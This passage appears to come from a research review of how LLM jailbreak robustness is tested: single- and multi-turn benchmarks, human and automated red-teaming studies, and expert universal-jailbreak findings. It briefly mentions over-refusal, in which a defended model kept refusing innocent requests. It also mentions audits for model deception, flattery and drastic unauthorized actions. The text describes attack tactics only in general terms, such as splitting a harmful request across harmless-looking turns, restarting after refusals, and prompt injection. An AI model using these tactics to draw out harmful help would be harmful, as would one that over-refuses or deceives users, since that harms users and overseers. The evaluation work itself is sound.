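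A group of models judges the replies together. MLCommons keeps the details secret so that developers can't use the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score. The grade depends mainly on a comparison with a reference system:

$$S^* = \frac{\text{share of the model's replies that violate the standard}}{\text{share of the reference system's replies that violate it}}$$

A chatbot is graded "Very Good" if its violation rate is at most 0.5 times the reference system's, and "Poor" if it is at least 3 times as high. If the reference system violates the standard on 2% of the 12,000 official prompts and a new chatbot does so on 0.9%, the ratio is 0.45 and the chatbot is graded Very Good, even though it gave 108 violating replies. "Excellent" allows at most 0.1%, or 12 replies. The reference score is the worse of the results from the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights, so a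 good grade means a chatbot did well compared with those models.

MLCommons has since drafted a jailbreak benchmark, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), that applies known attack techniques to AILuminate prompts. It mainly reports the Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe replies before the attack minus the share afterwards. In an example from MLCommons, a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned Good or Very Good grades under ordinary use, but that safety fell for every model tested with jailbreak prompts. The choice of attacker can therefore change the result a good deal, even in a single-turn test.

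Goel and colleagues planned a full version for early 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published a method for classifying single-turn attacks and stressed that it was not a benchmark release. In June, MLCommons still described the main benchmark as supporting only single-turn conversations, and the jailbreak benchmark was still a draft. In September, the MLCommons site menu listed AILuminate entries for safety, jailbreaks, agents and multimodal input, but none for multi-turn conversation.

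TrustLLM, which Cisco also classifies as single-turn, is broader than the other two. It evaluates models on six dimensions of trustworthiness, so an overall score may be a poor measure of how well a model resists attack.

### Turns, adaptiveness and who attacks

The number of turns in a test, whether the attacker uses the model's replies, and whether the attacker is a person or a machine can vary separately. A multi-turn test can therefore use a simple automated attacker, although people sometimes use "multi-turn" to mean a clever human one.

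| Test | Turns | Are replies used to choose the next message? | Who writes the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate's standard prompts | One | No | Contractors, sometimes with a model's help |
| TAP, an attack in HarmBench | One per attempt | Yes, between attempts | A model |
| Li and colleagues' conversations, replayed on a new model | Several | No | People, in advance |
| Li and colleagues' original tests | Several | Yes | People |
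| The student model that extracted answers from tutors | Several | Yes | A model |

In TAP, an attacking model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's replies. It sends each version in a fresh conversation, without the earlier attempts. The test is single-turn by the usual definition, even though the attacker may have used many replies to improve the prompt.

A tester could replay the user messages from Li and colleagues' human jailbreaks unchanged against another model, but each person wrote those messages in response to a particular model. If the new model refuses in turn 2, the third message may refer to help it never gave. A low attack success rate could then mean either that the model is robust or only that the recorded messages no longer fit the conversation.

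Single-turn and multi-turn tests may differ in more than the number of turns. Cisco sent each model the same 2,006 single prompts but let its multi-turn attackers adapt, so its figures combine the effects of a longer conversation and a more responsive attacker.

### Why the single-turn convention lasted

There are good reasons for testing with single messages, and cost is the simplest. If every message and reply has the same length, then in turn $k$ the model reads $k$ user messages and $k-1$ replies, or $2k-1$ pieces of text. Over $n$ turns this adds up to

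$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k-1) = n^2$$

In a 10-turn conversation, the model reads 100 times as much text as it does for a single message, and writes 10 times as much. An adaptive test also needs a person or another model to write the attacks.

The MLCommons paper *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) excludes multi-turn attacks mainly so that different organizations can run the same controlled test and auditors can check it. An adaptive conversation is harder to control, because two models that give different first replies will usually receive different second messages. The benchmark also tests each request with and without an attack to isolate the attack's effect.

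Single-turn tests are also easier to score, since the judge reads only one request and one reply. Even so, Maple and colleagues could not tell whether some apparent failures came from a generally weak judge or from blind spots for particular attacks, and they decided that publishing comparative results would risk misleading people. A judge scoring whole conversations would face the same problem with much more text to read.

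Finally, a shared test gives comparable figures. *HELM Safety* (2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. In response, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran five standard tests, including HarmBench, on 24 models. Before such work, a buyer comparing two developers' safety figures often had no test in common.

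These reasons justify keeping single-turn tests, particularly for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse, but not using the results as evidence about conversations. Fixed multi-turn scripts would share some of the advantages, because they are repeatable and send every model the same messages. A developer therefore doesn't have to go straight from single prompts to expensive human testing.

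### Safetywashing

Another criticism of safety benchmarks is that they may reward models simply for being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on many safety benchmarks follow general capability. They use the title word to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

They first collected chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put them on a common scale. They then calculated one capability score for each model $i$:

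$$C_i = (B \cdot v)_i$$

$B$ is the table of scores, with one row per model, and $v$ is the set of weights that best captures how the models differ (the first principal component). The resulting score, $C$, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the models' order on $C$ with their order on safety. The correlation runs from −100% for opposite orders to 100% for identical ones. They called a correlation below 40% low.

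Many benchmarks had high correlations, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, at 81.2%. Measures of robustness differed sharply:

| Robustness measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI, reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE, language tasks with typos, rewording and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++, a version with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
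| Jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreak prompts from TAP | −42.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts from GCG | −28.4% |

Scores on the older tests of robustness to tricky text mostly rose with capability. The more capable models in this sample, which dates from 2024 or earlier, tended to resist jailbreaks somewhat less well (hence the negative figures).

All three jailbreak sets used HarmBench's single-turn goals, and none of them followed capability. Cisco's report therefore goes further than these results allow when it says that meta-analyses link reporting a single-turn ASR to capability. Adding turns doesn't prevent a correlation with capability, since MT-Bench, a helpfulness test with multi-turn questions, had one of 78.7%. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

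### A threat model for a public chatbot

Suppose a company is about to release a free, general-purpose chatbot on the web and will keep the model's weights private. The company wants to know whether a determined individual could get harmful help from the chatbot. The settings below are invented, but each has a reason that the company could defend or change.

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
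| Access | 1 route, the public chat window, with all safeguards on | Outsiders have no other way in |
| Turns | Up to 20 per conversation | Nearly twice the average of about 11 turns at which the tutoring models leaked answers |
| Retries | Up to 5 per conversation | Users can edit a message and send it again |
| Restarts | Up to 9 per goal, making 10 conversations | Opening a new chat is free |
| Time | 2 hours per goal | A determined individual could spend an evening on it |
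| Skill | At least 1 year of red-teaming experience | Novices can copy what experts publish |
| Use of replies | The attacker reads 100% of them before choosing the next message | Any user can do this |

These limits allow 10 × (20 + 5) = 250 messages per goal. Using them all in two hours would leave about 29 seconds to write each message and read the reply. A person will therefore usually run out of time first, while an automated attacker may run out of messages.

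With 200 harmful goals, human testing could take 400 hours, or two full weeks for five testers. A program could send 200 single messages in minutes. The company might reasonably have an automated attacker pursue all 200 goals under the same limits and have people test only the 40 most serious, which would take them at most 80 hours. Another run with the safeguard classifiers off would show how much the result depends on them.

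If the company later releases the weights, it will need a different threat model. An attacker could run a private copy without the classifiers, use methods such as GCG, and keep retrying because there would be no account for the company to suspend.

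## Red-teaming with people

People were red-teaming chat models in conversation well before HarmBench and AILuminate appeared. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic exercise in which 324 crowdworkers held 38,961 conversations with the company's models and tried to get harmful replies out of them. The researchers asked for four turns per conversation but did not enforce a limit, and most conversations lasted between one and four turns. Single-turn testing is therefore mainly a feature of automated benchmarks rather than of red-teaming in general.

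The conversations also contradicted an earlier result from fixed prompts. Anthropic had found that a model wrote less toxic text if its input began with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. Against the crowdworkers, models with these samples were about as easy to attack as models with only one sample. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than people in a dialogue. Their study can't show whether the human attackers or the extra turns caused the different result.

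RLHF worked better. Larger models trained with it were harder to attack, at least according to an automatic harmlessness score, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

### How an exercise is run

Recruiting many testers doesn't guarantee a wide range of attacks. In Anthropic's exercise, about 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, and some testers were much more effective than others. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template and changed only a word or two each time.

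Li and colleagues used a smaller and more experienced group at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models commercially. Most of these testers had worked on at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada, so they would probably have missed any failures that appear only in other languages. Testers also need to know the subject when the harm is technical. OpenAI says the UK AISI team that tested its biosecurity safeguards had expertise in both red-teaming and biosecurity.

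The briefing sets out the goal and the rules. Ganguli and colleagues gave the crowdworkers a short list of example topics and asked them to keep to one topic per conversation, avoid obvious profanity and write down their plan before starting. They did not tell the workers which version of the model they were attacking. The workers had plenty of freedom to devise their own attacks, but none tried to obtain harmful computer code, although the models' training data included some code. Mentioning code in the instructions might have prompted such attacks, but it might also have discouraged other ideas.

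Testers also need a time limit that fits the threat model. Scale's testers had 30 minutes per attempt, and their successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. These averages leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The defence that people broke least often took 13.9 minutes on average to break, while one they broke much more often took 17.3. Li and colleagues point out that real attackers can take longer than half an hour, and usually want only a few things rather than 240.

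A good record includes the full conversation, the model's version and settings, the time taken, any restarts and the failed attempts. Scale's testers also recorded the main type of tactic and explained their choices, but the dataset that Scale released contains only successful jailbreaks, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. Anthropic's dataset includes the failures too. Its testers chose between two replies at every turn, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply.

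Someone other than the tester should then review the result. In Anthropic's exercise, testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers later rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share who would agree by chance. If pairs agree 75% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The testers and reviewers together reached only 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The reviewers alone reached 0.55. An ASR based on one person's opinion is therefore quite uncertain. Judging some replies also required specialist knowledge, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their crowdworkers had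 it.

Disclosure should give the people who can fix a failure time to do so. Li and colleagues got permission to attack the one proprietary model in their study, and before publishing, they told the creators of every defence what they had found. They also removed the models' replies from the released conversations and had lawyers check the data against US export rules, and they require researchers to apply for access. Ganguli and colleagues also released their data, after filtering out possible personal information, although they recognized that someone could use it to train a harmful model.

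Organizers have to look after people who spend their days reading and provoking harmful text. Anthropic consulted professionals who had managed such work at technology companies. It warned testers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged breaks. The reviewers read conversations they had not written, so Anthropic let them preview conversations and skip any they wished, gave them a shared chat channel with the researchers, and paid them by the hour instead of setting quotas.

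In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. That is reassuring, but the survey was optional, and reviewers who found the work distressing may have been less likely to answer.

### Scale AI's test of four defences

Li and colleagues tested whether four defences that had done well against automated single-turn attacks would also withstand people who could continue the conversation. All four were built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Testers tried to elicit 240 of HarmBench's harmful behaviours through a chat window, without access to the model's internals, and could choose between three settings for how random the replies were.

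Up to three testers tried to elicit each behaviour. The first had 30 minutes, then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second tester tried without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked every full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried, and a second reviewer checked any full success from that attempt. A behaviour counted as jailbroken only if GPT-4o also judged the reply harmful.

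For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings. Four used only the model's output, and two also used its internals. In the table's pooled figure, a behaviour counts as jailbroken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Approach | ASR, people | ASR, six automated attacks pooled | ASR, best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Disrupts the internal activity behind harmful output | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
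| LAT | Adversarial training on internal activity | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through a reply | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | A commercial model that uses an approach related to RR | 70.4% | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 0% (from an earlier paper) |

People did better than the automated attacks against every defence. On the three defences where Li and colleagues ran both kinds of attack, people's success rate was higher than that of the pooled automated attacks by between 19.6 percentage points (DERTA) and 65.4 (LAT). Relying on one automated attack is also risky, since the pool elicited almost twice as many harmful behaviours from DERTA as the best single attack did.

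Li and colleagues conclude that automated results are not necessarily a good proxy for how well a defence works against people. Their data support this strongly for the level of risk but only weakly for the ranking of defences. RR, LAT and DERTA rank in the same order under automated and human attacks. Only CYGNET changes position, falling behind RR under human attacks, and its automated results come from a different paper.

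They also tested a model trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. People recovered the answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the pooled automated attacks. The testers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total, so this result is not comparable with those in the table.

### Whether the extra turns explain the gap

The people in Scale's study could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed in one turn. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing more turns. That would have required a group of people limited to a single message, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

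Their best evidence for the importance of turns is that 91.62% of the successful HarmBench conversations used more than one. Some of the successful tactics need several turns because each message looks harmless and only the series adds up to a harmful request, much as the tutoring bot's hints added up to the answer. But the testers had no reason to hurry, so the figure doesn't show how many conversations needed more than one turn. A tester who opens with a harmless question uses two turns even if the second message would have worked alone. A tester who tries again after a refusal gets another attempt as well as another turn, and the extra attempt may explain the success.

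The study does not show how often people would succeed if they could send only one message, and a rough calculation gives only a minimum. The human results in the table amount to 685 successes in 960 trials (240 behaviours for each of four defences). If 8.38% of those successes took one message, people succeeded that way about 57 times, or in 6% of trials. Testers limited to one message would have put more work into it, so their success rate might have been 10% or 50%.

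People could send as many messages as they liked within half an hour, and up to three of them worked on each behaviour. Human testing cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

The judging also differed slightly, probably to the human testers' disadvantage. For automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the replies first, then people checked those it had marked harmful and rejected 166 of them. For human attacks, GPT-4o came last and could only remove successes that reviewers had already approved. With RR it accepted 88.4% of them, so without this filter the human ASR would have been about 58% instead of 51.7%.

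The comparison is weakest for CYGNET. Li and colleagues took its automated results from the original paper and may have used a different system prompt, so they advise against comparing the figures directly. Their 70.4% ASR is also conservative. CYGNET's chat window ends a conversation when it detects harmful content, but the testers used an API that let them continue. Counting their successes after that point would raise the ASR to 77.5%.

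None of these differences affects the study's most practical finding, that skilled people using only a chat window broke all four defences on more than half of the behaviours. A low ASR from automated single-turn attacks could not have ruled that out. The study does not establish that the extra turns caused the gap, or that adding turns to an automated attack would close it.

A later experiment suggests that weak automated attacks account for part of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. The ASRs originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks had ASRs above 90% against most of the 12. None of the defences, which included the technique behind RR and CYGNET, proved robust. Scale ran its automated attacks with default settings, so they were probably weaker than they could have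 been.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in prompt injection, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. Participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. They submitted their inputs one at a time, so they didn't need a long conversation to beat the fixed attacks. On two of the defences they produced 265 and 178 successful attacks, but an automated search that adapted to the defence also succeeded more than 95% of the time on both. Prompt injection differs from persuading a chatbot over several turns, so the contest can't establish what caused the gap in Scale's study, but it makes it less plausible that the multiple turns account for all of it.

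### Expert testing since 2025

Scale's percentages come from 2024 and from a small model without safeguard classifiers, so they should not be applied to current products. Companies now put several layers of protection around much more capable models. Reports on recent expert testing often give the time it took to find a universal jailbreak.

The time it takes to break a model can be more informative than the attack success rate per attempt, which may be low even when every model eventually fails. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that UK AISI's evaluations covered 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. All 22 models were vulnerable, although only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded if each behaviour came from a separate attempt.

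The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known method needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards on biological misuse requests. Breaking the later system's safeguards took a new method and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute's testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined.

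Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend best. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that developing an attack took about five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company that advertises its strongest figure may therefore be describing a small part of its product. These times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

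UK AISI's testers sometimes have more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them models with some protections removed and unreleased versions of its safeguards, and let them switch off individual safeguards. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for harm. This access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, so the hours these experts spend are not a direct estimate of how long an outsider would need.

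Results from 2026 show that newer models still fail under expert attack. The Decoder reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied for the test. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, these included multi-turn tasks in which the model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out a series of steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

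GPT-5.6 is an example of how much the testing method can affect the result. According to OpenAI's system card, as cited by the security company Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones. In July 2026, the search described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

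These results are compatible. FAR.AI tested the model after the repairs and combined public techniques, while UK AISI's experts tested pre-launch versions and could invent new techniques. A buyer who saw only FAR.AI's later result would think the model safer than the two results together justify.

OpenAI has since reported, in its overview of GPT-6 Astra, that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. On the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large gain, but the refusal rate does not measure how many hours an independent expert would now need to jailbreak the model.

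Red-teaming exercises with people can also focus on single-turn attacks. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes an OpenAI bounty of $25,000 for a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. To win, a person had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions from a clean chat. Such a contest is good for finding reusable prompts. OpenAI also offered smaller awards for partial success, but the main prize gives people little reason to try slow conversations, so the company would learn little about those from a contest with few successful entries.

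### What people find, and what they cost

People are particularly useful for finding failures that nobody thought to list. When reviewers sorted a sample of Anthropic's conversations into 20 categories of harm, "Other" was among the common labels. Testers were also relatively successful with requests involving lying, cheating and similar unethical behaviour, perhaps because these are subtler than requests for offensive language. In Scale's study, people elicited some kinds of harm, such as harassment and bullying, more easily than automated attacks did.

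Human testers can describe what a model is like to use as well as whether their attacks worked. One of Scale's testers complained that a harmless question about what doctors do could make RR produce gibberish when its reply mentioned disease. Another found that after LAT had refused a harmful request, it sometimes refused innocent ones too, and it was very hard to get it to answer normally again. Both are cases of over-refusal, and the second appears only in a multi-turn conversation. An automated test that counts harmful replies would record both as successful defences.

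But people also miss attacks. Anthropic's staff found a class of successful attacks that did not appear in the crowdworkers' 38,961 conversations. Automated testing can also find important weaknesses. OpenAI says intensive automated red-teaming uncovered universal jailbreaks in its systems, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces them even against the best-defended models.

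Many expert teams therefore combine manual and automated attacks. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four UK AISI experts who asked a chatbot about a biological weapon in various ways. When it refused, they used a program to send thousands more prompts, and the chatbot eventually complied. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI found that 46% of expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of randomly assembled ones, an even larger advantage than on Grok 4.5.

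This expertise is expensive. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per conversation, and estimated that staff and computing raised the total at least tenfold. In Scale's main study, one tester spending the full 30 minutes on each of the 240 behaviours against each of the four defences would need 480 hours, not counting the time of second and third testers or reviewers.

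Specialized subjects cost more still. In the test of forgotten biological knowledge, 240 hours of work recovered the answers to 22 questions, or about 11 hours for each. The successful attempts took only 20.5 minutes on average, so testers presumably spent most of their time on attempts that failed. (They had no technical background in biosecurity, and specialists might have been faster.)

The cost per question can overstate the cost of an attack, because once an expert has spent seven hours on a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it on many requests at almost no extra cost until the developer finds and blocks it.

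## Red-teaming with automated conversations

Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, so developers also have one language model hold test conversations with another. Automation makes thousands of conversations practical, but the testing model may do its job badly, and this can go unnoticed because few people will read that many conversations.

### The parts of an automated test

In an automated multi-turn test, a tester model writes the user's messages and a target model answers them. The test also has a judge, a turn limit and a log. The student model that got answers out of the tutoring models was a tester model.

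The tester and the target need different information. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, the tester receives a description of the user it plays, a scenario, the kind of harm to look for and instructions to apply pressure. The target receives only its own character description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to reply. If the target could see the goal of the test, it could avoid that one harm. The judge labels each conversation safe or unsafe and lists the turns that contain evidence of harm, so a person can check the verdict quickly.

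*CompanionSafe* uses limits of one, three, five and seven turns, and generates 1,300 new conversations for each. Cutting the seven-turn conversations short would take less computation, but a tester given seven turns may open gently, in which case its first message would be a poor guide to what it could do with only one.

The log should record each model's input as well as its output. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source testing tool, can display a conversation from the perspective of the tester, the target, or an outside observer. It also shows the branches where the tester went back and tried something else.

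The log should also include the settings, because they can change the result even if the target stays the same. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that keeps all the settings in one written specification. In the paper's deception test of 120 six-turn conversations, with Grok 4.3 playing the user, GPT-5.5 followed the rules in 82% of them. Three repeat runs with the same scenarios gave results between 82% and 87%. When GPT-5.5 played the user instead, the figure rose above 90%. Changing the judge also changed the result. A buyer should therefore ask which model played the user.

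### Fixed scripts and adaptive testers

A tester model can write each message in response to the target's replies, or write all its messages in advance as a fixed script.

Scripts take less compute to run because the same user messages can be reused for each new target, which makes large collections practical. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its 10,389 scripted conversations with two earlier collections, whose creators developed the conversations interactively against particular models. The larger of those two contains 2,037.

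Scripts are also easier to repeat. An adaptive tester changes its messages from run to run, which probably contributed to the spread of 82% to 87% in the Microsoft test.

Adaptive testers are more realistic than scripts, at least when the target refuses and the next scripted message no longer fits. Song and colleagues had a model rate how naturally conversations flowed, from 0 to 1. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, their scripts scored 0.947 and an adaptive method scored 0.879. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scripts scored 0.706 and the adaptive method 0.756. GPT-4.1-mini rarely refuses, whereas Llama 3.1 tends to refuse briefly and close the discussion. These results cover only two targets, but they suggest that scripts are least realistic against the models that refuse most.

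Scripts can also become less effective as models change. Song and colleagues replayed the human jailbreaks that Li and colleagues had collected in 2024. On GPT-4.1-mini, the ASR was 40.2% under one judge and 70.1% under another. On the newer GPT-5, it was 8.7% and 42.2%. The rates differ widely between judges, but both are lower on the newer model. This could mean that GPT-5 is safer in general, or only that it handles these conversations better.

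Publication may speed this up, because developers can train on published prompts. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found that models refused 49% of opening messages from a public benchmark but only 12% of new ones that people wrote for the study. The Amazon researchers suspect that developers optimized their models for the benchmark, though the benchmark's questions were also more direct.

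An adaptive tester stays useful longer than a fixed script because it can react to a new model's replies. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, distinguishes between what an attacker can learn from the target during the test and how the target handles a fixed set of attacks. A developer can reasonably use scripts to check whether a new version is worse, and adaptive testers to look for failures nobody has seen yet.

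### Safety scores over five rounds

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, an early automated test from 2024, tracked models' safety from turn to turn. The tester was a model trained on Anthropic's 38,961 red-team dialogues to write the human attackers' messages. It held five-round conversations with six small open models, starting from 2,000 prepared questions, and a reward model scored the safety of every reply.

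Average scores fell steadily in four of the six models, but in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B they fell and then recovered. The researchers speculate that these two models were only partly aligned, since they often acknowledged that a request was problematic but answered it anyway. After further safety training, Zephyr's scores were higher overall but fell steadily, like those of the other four models. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safest of the six on single questions, also declined steadily, so a steady decline does not by itself mean that a model is weak.

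The researchers also defined a flipping rate, intended to measure how often a model goes from safe to unsafe replies during a conversation. If $r_i$ is the safety score of the reply in turn $i$, $N$ is the number of turns and $\tau$ is a threshold that the tester chooses, then

$$\text{flipping rate} = \text{share of conversations in which } \max_{1 \le i < N}\,(r_i - r_{i+1}) \ge \tau$$

A conversation counts as a flip if the score drops by at least $\tau$ between one reply and the next, whatever level it ends at. With $\tau = 6$, a conversation with scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 would not count, because the model loses 8 points overall but never more than 2 at a time. A conversation with scores of 14, 7, 7, 7 and 7 would count, even though its last reply is safer than the last reply in the first conversation.

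The flipping rate therefore detects sudden drops in safety but can miss a gradual decline, such as the tutoring bot's series of hints. Evaluators who use it should also report how many conversations fell below a fixed safety level.

The flipping rate also depends on the tester. When the researchers trained their tester further on the messages that had drawn the worst replies, the rate rose for all three models they retested. It rose most for the models that had flipped least often, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, so some of their apparent robustness had come from a weak tester.

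Five rounds may also be too few to show how far safety can fall. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models, each against a persistent user played by a second copy of the same model. At first, 85–100% of replies were safe, but the share fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the 51st. (The paper counts messages rather than replies, so it lists these depths as 11 and 101.) The experiment used only two harmful requests and one automatic judge, and Salmani and Lewis present it as a proof of concept.

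They also had the judge label the tester's messages, which few studies do. Those messages generally became milder as the conversations went on, while the target's replies became less safe, so harsher requests alone can't explain the decline. However, the conversations continued after the first harmful reply, and many had presumably reached that point long before the 51st reply. The late figures therefore reflect how a model behaves after it has started to fail as well as how long it stays safe.

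### Amazon's test in seven languages

Singhania and colleagues tested six models, including several versions of Llama, in seven languages. Each conversation had five turns and began with one of 1,485 opening messages, most written by models and some by people, on subjects such as self-injury, privacy and misinformation. A tester model wrote each later message in English. Translation software translated it into the language being tested and the reply back into English, and a judge assessed the English version.

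In this study, the ASR at turn 5 is the share of conversations with a harmful reply in turn 5 or earlier. A later refusal doesn't cancel a success, so the ASR can't fall as a conversation gets longer, whereas the average safety scores in the 2024 study could recover after a drop.

According to the Amazon paper's summary, models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English than after one, and up to 195% more vulnerable in other languages than in a single English turn. Both are relative increases. The table shows the underlying rates, which exclude the two smallest models.

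| Test | ASR | Increase over one turn in English, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, one turn | 21% | – | – |
| Japanese, one turn | 34% | 13 | 62% |
| English, five turns | 36% | 15 | 71% |
| Japanese, five turns | 62% | 41 | 195% |

The 71% is a relative increase, since the ASR rose 15 percentage points, from 21% to 36%. Relative increases can look large when the starting rate is low. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, is an increase of 200%. The 195% combines a change of language with four extra turns. In Japanese alone, the extra turns raised the ASR from 34% to 62%, a relative increase of 82%.

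The second turn raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 30% to 40% in relative terms, and the fifth by only 5% to 7%, so a two-turn test with this tester would have revealed a good part of the problem. This won't hold for every task, because the tutoring models usually lasted much longer before failing.

Some weaknesses appeared only after the first turn. German and English had similar attack success rates at the start, but after five turns German's was about 7 percentage points higher. A company that tested both languages only with single messages would have concluded that its safety training worked about equally well in both.

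The test may also understate what a person could do, because a person could restart in a new chat after a refusal and the tester could not. The target refused the opening message in 29% of the conversations, and only 6.6% of those conversations succeeded, compared with 54.7% overall. The refused messages were probably more blatant, so the refusal itself may not explain the whole difference.

### One turn and several in MultiBreak

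MultiBreak's 10,389 scripts cover 2,665 distinct harmful goals and run from two to six turns. Song and colleagues trained models to write the scripts, tried them on four open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of target and judge. Because the scripts were selected for success, their attack success rates are high (about 75% or 80% on GPT-4.1-mini at the first attempt, depending on the judge) and don't estimate how often an ordinary multi-turn attack would succeed.

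The same selection makes it harder to compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues used another program to write single-message attacks for the same harmful goals. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts did better by up to 44.8%, apparently in percentage points.

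But the scripts were in the set because they had already worked on other models. The five categories were also chosen because their single-message results were low. Some of those results may have been low by chance, which would exaggerate the gain.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids some of these problems. Song and colleagues sent 50 new harmful requests to three models unchanged, then had the trained script-writers turn the same requests into conversations. The researchers don't mention discarding the scripts that failed.

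| Target | ASR, original request | ASR, 2–6 turns | ASR, 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Scripts still succeeded more often than single messages, but only by 3 to 13 percentage points, and for Llama the longer scripts did worse than the shorter ones. The extra turns alone may not explain these gaps, because the scripts used persuasion while the single messages were plain requests. The sample was also small, so a single-message attack success rate of 8% means only four successes in 50 requests. The experiment supports a modest advantage for multi-turn scripts on these small models, much smaller than the main comparison suggests.

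### Auditing agents

The tests described so far check for harmful replies to harmful requests. Auditing agents look for a wider range of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user, flattering them or taking drastic action without permission. In *Petri*, a researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation and what to look for in it. A tester model called the auditor then writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user, and makes up the results when the target tries to use software tools. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales by default.

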